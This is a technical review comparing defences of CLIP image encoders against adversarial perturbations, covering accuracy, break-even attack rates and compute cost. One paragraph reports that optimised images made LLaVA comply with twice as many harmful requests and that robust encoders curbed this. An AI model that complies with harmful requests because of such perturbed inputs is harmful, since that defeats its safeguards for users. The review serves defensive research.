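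The same default probably explains most of ATAC's result under AutoAttack. On six datasets at 4/255, its accuracy was 81.4 per cent under PGD and 60.2 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure nearly matches undefended CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.8 per cent, and the two are within three points on every dataset. Under PGD, label information in the perturbations lets ATAC correct some of CLIP's ordinary mistakes. AutoAttack doesn't perturb images that CLIP already misclassifies, so ATAC can only restore answers CLIP got right. It restored nearly all of them, a strong result against an attacker who doesn't know about ATAC.

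ATAC did much worse when Su and Balogh changed the attacker's goal. None of these attacks uses any knowledge of ATAC:

| Attack on bare CLIP | ATAC's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD at 4/255 | 81.4 |
| PGD that stops once CLIP is wrong | 54.1 |
| Moving the embedding as far as possible, without the label | 37.5 |
| Pushing the image towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4 |
| Ordinary PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.7 |

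ATAC was most accurate against the attack with by far the largest budget, which can change each pixel value by half its full range. Su and Balogh attribute this to the attack revealing the most about the correct label. An attack aimed at a particular wrong class reveals less, and an attacker who wanted a specific wrong answer from CLIP would use that kind anyway.

AutoAttack includes attacks of this kind, but it runs its attacks in sequence and drops an image after the first success. The first attack, which only pushes the prediction away from the correct class, nearly always succeeds against bare CLIP, so the others rarely run. A defence can therefore do well under the full AutoAttack and still be vulnerable to one of its attacks.

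TTC's robustness also depends on the attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues on ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 25.4 per cent accuracy against PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class, but only 2.7 per cent when the attack lowered the image's similarity to the correct text. Croce and colleagues had already found that the most effective attack varied from one defence to another, so ranking these methods by a single standard attack is unreliable.

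A defence that works for classification may also fail when the attacker targets another task. Chen and colleagues attacked LLaVA's captions and answers at 4/255, without accounting for any defence. LLaVA's average score over four datasets was 80.7 on clean images and 16.2 under attack. DBD raised the score under attack only to 18.6, though it had classified more than 90 per cent of attacked images correctly in its developers' tests. TTC raised the score to 29.1 and SmoothShift raised it to 70.1. DBD may do badly here because it corrects a single image embedding, while LLaVA uses features from many parts of the image.

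### When the attacker doesn't know the defence

*Beyond False Stability* argues that the usual test is realistic because attackers often rely on a public model and don't know what defence an operator has added. This is reasonable for some uses of CLIP. Someone who posts an altered image online to mislead any system built on CLIP can't tailor it to every operator's defence. The assumption also fits a company that sorts its own photo archive with CLIP, as long as outsiders can't see the results or find out how the system works.

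The paper also argues that the assumption suits its method because the strong noise serves only to detect attacks. This argument is weaker, since CLIP-MAD targets this kind of detection signal. The paper also tested three other attacks, which lowered the average of clean and robust accuracy for TTC with the new gate by at most 1.2 points. None of them took the gate into account, so these tests don't resolve the objection either.

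If attackers are assumed to know only the public model, the same assumption should apply when fine-tuned encoders are tested. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) appears to have tested FARE this way. The attacks barely lowered FARE's accuracy, so it trailed CSR mostly because its clean accuracy was lower.

It is a poor assumption that a defence will stay secret in software that anyone can download and inspect, and a doubtful one for an upload filter that lets people try again after a rejection. Croce and colleagues' label-only attack on Anti-adversary used up to 10,000 queries per image and needed no access to the classifier's weights. An operator can make such attacks harder by limiting repeated attempts, but the methods and often the code for these defences are public, so a determined attacker can prepare for the likely ones in advance.

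## What each approach costs in accuracy and computing time

Most defences lower CLIP's accuracy on clean images and raise it on attacked ones, so whether a defence helps overall depends on how common attacks are. Let $q$ be the share of incoming images that attackers have altered. If a defence loses $L$ points of clean accuracy and gains $G$ points of robust accuracy compared with undefended CLIP, overall accuracy changes by

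$$qG-(1-q)L,$$

which is positive when

$$q>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even share. The table shows this share for the averages that Xing and colleagues measured on 16 datasets with ViT-B/32. In the last column, the encoders were fine-tuned at 4/255, and TTC took five steps.

| Defence | Clean loss at 1/255 (points) | Robust gain at 1/255 (points) | Break-even at 1/255 (%) | Break-even at 4/255 (%) |
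|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1.8 | 36.5 | 5 | 21 |
| FARE | 10.5 | 17.3 | 38 | 81 |
| PMG-AFT | 19.2 | 26.1 | 42 | 69 |
| TeCoA | 21.3 | 23.8 | 47 | 72 |

By these figures, TeCoA makes CLIP more accurate overall only if attackers have altered nearly half of the images. Averaging predictions over flipped and cropped copies of each image (TTE) slightly raised clean accuracy, so it helps however few images attackers have altered. It raised accuracy on attacked images by 30.6 points at 1/255, but by only 7.7 at 4/255.

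TTC's break-even share of 5 per cent applies only if the attacker ignores TTC, whereas the attacks on the fine-tuned encoders targeted the whole defence. When Su and Balogh's attack took TTC into account, accuracy with TTC was only 1.1 per cent at 4/255. Combined with the 5.5 points of clean accuracy that TTC lost in its five-step setting, that result gives a break-even share of roughly 85 per cent, which is higher than for any of the three fine-tuned encoders. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different datasets.

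The scoring method can also favour test-time defences. Some papers attack even the images that CLIP already gets wrong, and a defence can then correct them by using label information in the perturbation. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage and find it especially severe for defences that correct embeddings. They attacked only images that CLIP classified correctly, and on their 12 datasets the break-even share at 1/255 was 12 per cent for TTC and 2 per cent for ReACT-CLIP, again with attacks that ignore the defence.

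Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If a successful attack does $w$ times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share becomes

$$\frac{L}{L+wG}.$$

With $w=10$, the shares at 1/255 fall to about 8 per cent for TeCoA, 6 per cent for FARE and less than 1 per cent for TTC. Adversarial fine-tuning could therefore be worthwhile for a filter that people have a strong motive to evade, even at attack rates too low to justify it for sorting holiday photographs.

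The break-even share compares a defence with no defence, so it doesn't show which of two defences is better. At 1/255, FARE has a lower break-even share than TeCoA, but TeCoA is more robust and has higher overall accuracy once attackers have altered more than 62 per cent of the images.

### Other training sets and encoders

The encoders in the table were fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, so their results are worse than the methods can achieve. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trained the same methods on ImageNet, also with ViT-B/32. Its results under AutoAttack at 1/255 give break-even shares of 11 per cent for FARE, 19 per cent for PMG-AFT and 25 per cent for TeCoA. The datasets differ slightly, but each share is at most slightly more than half the earlier figure.

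Schlarmann and colleagues also trained on ImageNet, using the larger ViT-L/14. The clean accuracy a defence loses can be expressed as a share of the sum of that loss and the robust accuracy it gains. For encoders trained and attacked at 2/255, this share is 12 per cent for FARE and 23 per cent for TeCoA, calculated from their average accuracies. It varies widely between datasets. For FARE it is about 1 per cent on STL10, 3 on pets, 22 on cars and 46 on aircraft. On EuroSAT it is 86 per cent, because FARE lost 37.2 points of clean accuracy and gained only 6.2 points of robust accuracy. An operator deciding whether a defence is worthwhile should measure both the loss and the gain on images from the intended task.

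ΔCLIP, the encoder trained on attacked web images, would match the overall accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 if about 2 per cent of images were attacked with perturbations of up to 4/255. ΔCLIP is the larger model, though, which probably offsets some of the accuracy on clean images that it lost through adversarial training.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* compares fine-tuned encoders, also trained on ImageNet, with test-time defences on CLIP models of different sizes. These are the clean accuracies for the smallest and largest:

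| Defence | ViT-B/32: ImageNet (%) | CIFAR10 (%) | Average of 16 (%) | ViT-L/14: ImageNet (%) | CIFAR10 (%) | Average of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 86.1 | 60.5 | 69.9 | 93.4 | 69.8 |
| TeCoA | 51.2 | 50.3 | 39.8 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 49.9 |
| FARE | 42.4 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 63.9 | 76.6 | 56.5 |
| TTC | 44.0 | 87.6 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 94.1 | 62.6 |
| CSR | 56.8 | 86.1 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 68.6 |

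With the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, TeCoA's accuracy loss on ImageNet, its training set, falls from 6.6 points to 0.7. The average loss on the other 15 datasets barely changes, from 21.7 points with the small encoder to 21.2 with the large one. On CIFAR10, TeCoA loses nearly 20 points even with ViT-L/14. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore overstate the benefit of a larger encoder.

These losses are about twice those in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, where TeCoA lost 10.7 points after training on ImageNet at 1/255. The difference probably comes from the perturbation budget used in training. TeCoA's accuracy of 34.5 per cent on StanfordCars with ViT-L/14 is much closer to the 37.9 per cent that Schlarmann and colleagues found after training at 4/255 than to the 50.1 per cent they found at 2/255.

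The robust accuracies in the same comparison are unsuitable for calculating a break-even point for the fine-tuned encoders, because the attacks probably targeted the original CLIP.

For the test-time defences, the effect of the encoder can at least be measured against an attacker who ignores the defence. TTC's break-even share at 1/255 is 11 per cent on ViT-B/32, 27 per cent on ViT-B/16 and 21 per cent on ViT-L/14, while CSR's is between 1 and 2 per cent on all three.

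### Running time and training cost

A fine-tuned encoder classifies an image as quickly as the original, while a test-time defence adds work to every image or to those that its gate flags. Wang and colleagues, who developed Backdoor as Probe, timed several defences on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The table adds CSR's times from its own paper, which used the same type of card:

| Defence | Clean image (ms) | Attacked image (ms) |
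|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| TTE | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| CSR | 4.2 | 26.2 |
| Backdoor as Probe | 3.8 | 57.4 |
| TTC | 33.2 | 35.1 |
| R-TPT | 176.5 | 176.2 |

At these speeds, one card takes less than an hour to classify a million images with plain CLIP, about nine and a half hours with TTC, and two days with R-TPT. R-TPT is slow because, for each image, it classifies 64 views and tunes the prompt.

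TTE seems to add little computing time even though it classifies nine copies of each image, probably because the GPU processes the copies together and would otherwise be partly idle. A busy server that already fills its GPU with images from many users would have little spare capacity, so TTE's computing time there could be closer to nine times that of plain CLIP.

TTC takes almost as long on clean images as on attacked ones, even though its gate is meant to exempt clean images from the counterattack. Either the gate fails to exempt most of them, or the code computes the counterattack for every image and then discards it for images the gate exempts. CSR and Backdoor as Probe save time on clean images, so their average time per image depends on the attack rate and the false alarm rate. Backdoor as Probe takes 3.6 milliseconds to check an image and another 53.9 to correct it. If it flagged 5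 per cent of clean images, the rate used to set its threshold, clean images would take about 6.3 milliseconds on average instead of the reported 3.8.

ReACT-CLIP computes no gradients. It needs about 14 passes through the encoder for an image it corrects and about four for an image it leaves unchanged.

Fine-tuning requires most of its extra computation before the model is used. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE by going through ImageNet's 1.28 million images twice, with ten attack steps and one weight update per image each time, or about 28 million forward-and-backward passes through the encoder. TTC's counterattack takes two forward-and-backward passes per image, plus a few forward ones. On the same encoder, TTC would therefore use more computation than all of FARE's training after roughly ten million images. A service that handles a million images a day would reach that point in less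 than two weeks, while a researcher with a few thousand images never would. ΔCLIP trained for a week on a large cluster, which would take far longer to offset unless many users shared the model.

### Adding a test-time defence to a fine-tuned encoder

Because fine-tuning changes the weights and TTC changes the image, a defender can use both. Xing and colleagues tested the combination at 1/255, with attacks on each encoder that ignored TTC. The last column gives TTC's gain as a share of the gap between the encoder's own clean and robust accuracy:

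| Encoder | Robust alone (%) | Robust with TTC (%) | Clean with TTC (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.70 | 39.17 | 59.75 | 62 |
| FARE | 20.00 | 33.85 | 49.92 | 45 |
| TeCoA | 26.54 | 29.06 | 39.81 | 18 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.76 | 30.81 | 41.89 | 15 |

TTC adds little to TeCoA's accuracy on attacked images, partly because there is little room for improvement. TeCoA's accuracy on clean images is only 40.25 per cent, so undoing every attack would add less than 14 points. TTC also closes a much smaller share of the gap between clean and attacked accuracy for TeCoA than it does for FARE.

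The main reason is that TTC relies on the encoder's response to small changes, which adversarial fine-tuning reduces. FARE's encoder remained more responsive, which also fits its lower robustness without TTC. The fine-tuned embeddings moved so little under noise that Xing and colleagues had to run TTC's gate on the original encoder. Combining TTC with adversarial fine-tuning therefore requires keeping both encoders in memory.

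All three combinations scored lower than TTC on the original CLIP, for both clean and attacked images. Combining TTC with a fine-tuned encoder could still help if an attacker defeats TTC, because the original encoder has almost no robustness, while a fine-tuned one should still resist some attacks. It may resist fewer than it would alone, since Croce and colleagues found that some test-time defences weaken a robust classifier and increase computing time.

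Defences that don't need a responsive encoder may combine better with fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues added several test-time defences to TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. SmoothShift had the highest robust accuracy on all eight classification datasets with both encoders. The attacks in these tests were also generated without taking the test-time defences into account.

### CLIP inside larger models

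When CLIP serves as the image encoder of a larger model, FARE keeps most of its advantage over TeCoA, but the ranking of test-time defences changes. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA and averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. With encoders trained at 2/255, the average score under attack at that budget was 33.2 for FARE and 28.3 for TeCoA, compared with 2.3 for the original. The break-even share works out at 14 per cent for FARE and 36 for TeCoA. In OpenFlamingo, it is 8 per cent for FARE and 28 for TeCoA. (The average mixes captioning scores with percentages, so these shares are approximate.)

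How much accuracy a defence loses on clean images depends on the task. With FARE, LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 64.5 to 63.4 per cent on illustrated science questions, but from 37.1 to 31.9 per cent on questions about text in images. Reading small letters probably requires more of the fine detail that adversarial training causes an encoder to discard.

Fine-tuned encoders also helped against jailbreaks, in this test images optimised to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was clean and 24 when it was perturbed by up to 16/255. With TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255, it complied with 14 and 15 requests under attack, about as many as with clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that stronger jailbreaks could reduce this benefit.

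Chen and colleagues compared test-time defences on LLaVA using the same four datasets, and on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that accepts images. R-LLaVA-G is a version of LLaVA with robust training, and total variation minimisation is an older image-smoothing method. All the attacks had a budget of 4/255:

| Defence | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | Qwen, text in images, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
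| None | 80.7 | 16.2 | 4.4 |
| R-LLaVA-G | 65.9 | 45.1 | |
| ET3 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 4.6 |
| TTC | 78.4 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| CSR | 78.8 | 49.3 | 4.9 |
| Total variation minimisation | 79.8 | 55.8 | 50.3 |
| AOM | 78.8 | 61.5 | 45.6 |
| SmoothShift | 79.0 | 70.1 | 56.2 |

TTC and ET3, which use gradients to search for a correction, did worse than a smoothing method that predates CLIP. SmoothShift did best on both models and needs no extra passes through them. However, the attacks did not account for the test-time defences and were weaker than those of Schlarmann and colleagues, which had reduced undefended LLaVA's score to 1.0.

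The ranking can depend heavily on the model and the attack, as CSR's results show. In its developers' test, CSR raised the captioning accuracy of an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 18 to 57 per cent under attacks computed on other models with a budget of 16/255. Chen and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-4B directly and found that CSR raised accuracy under attack by half a percentage point and lowered clean accuracy from 71.1 to 65.7 per cent.
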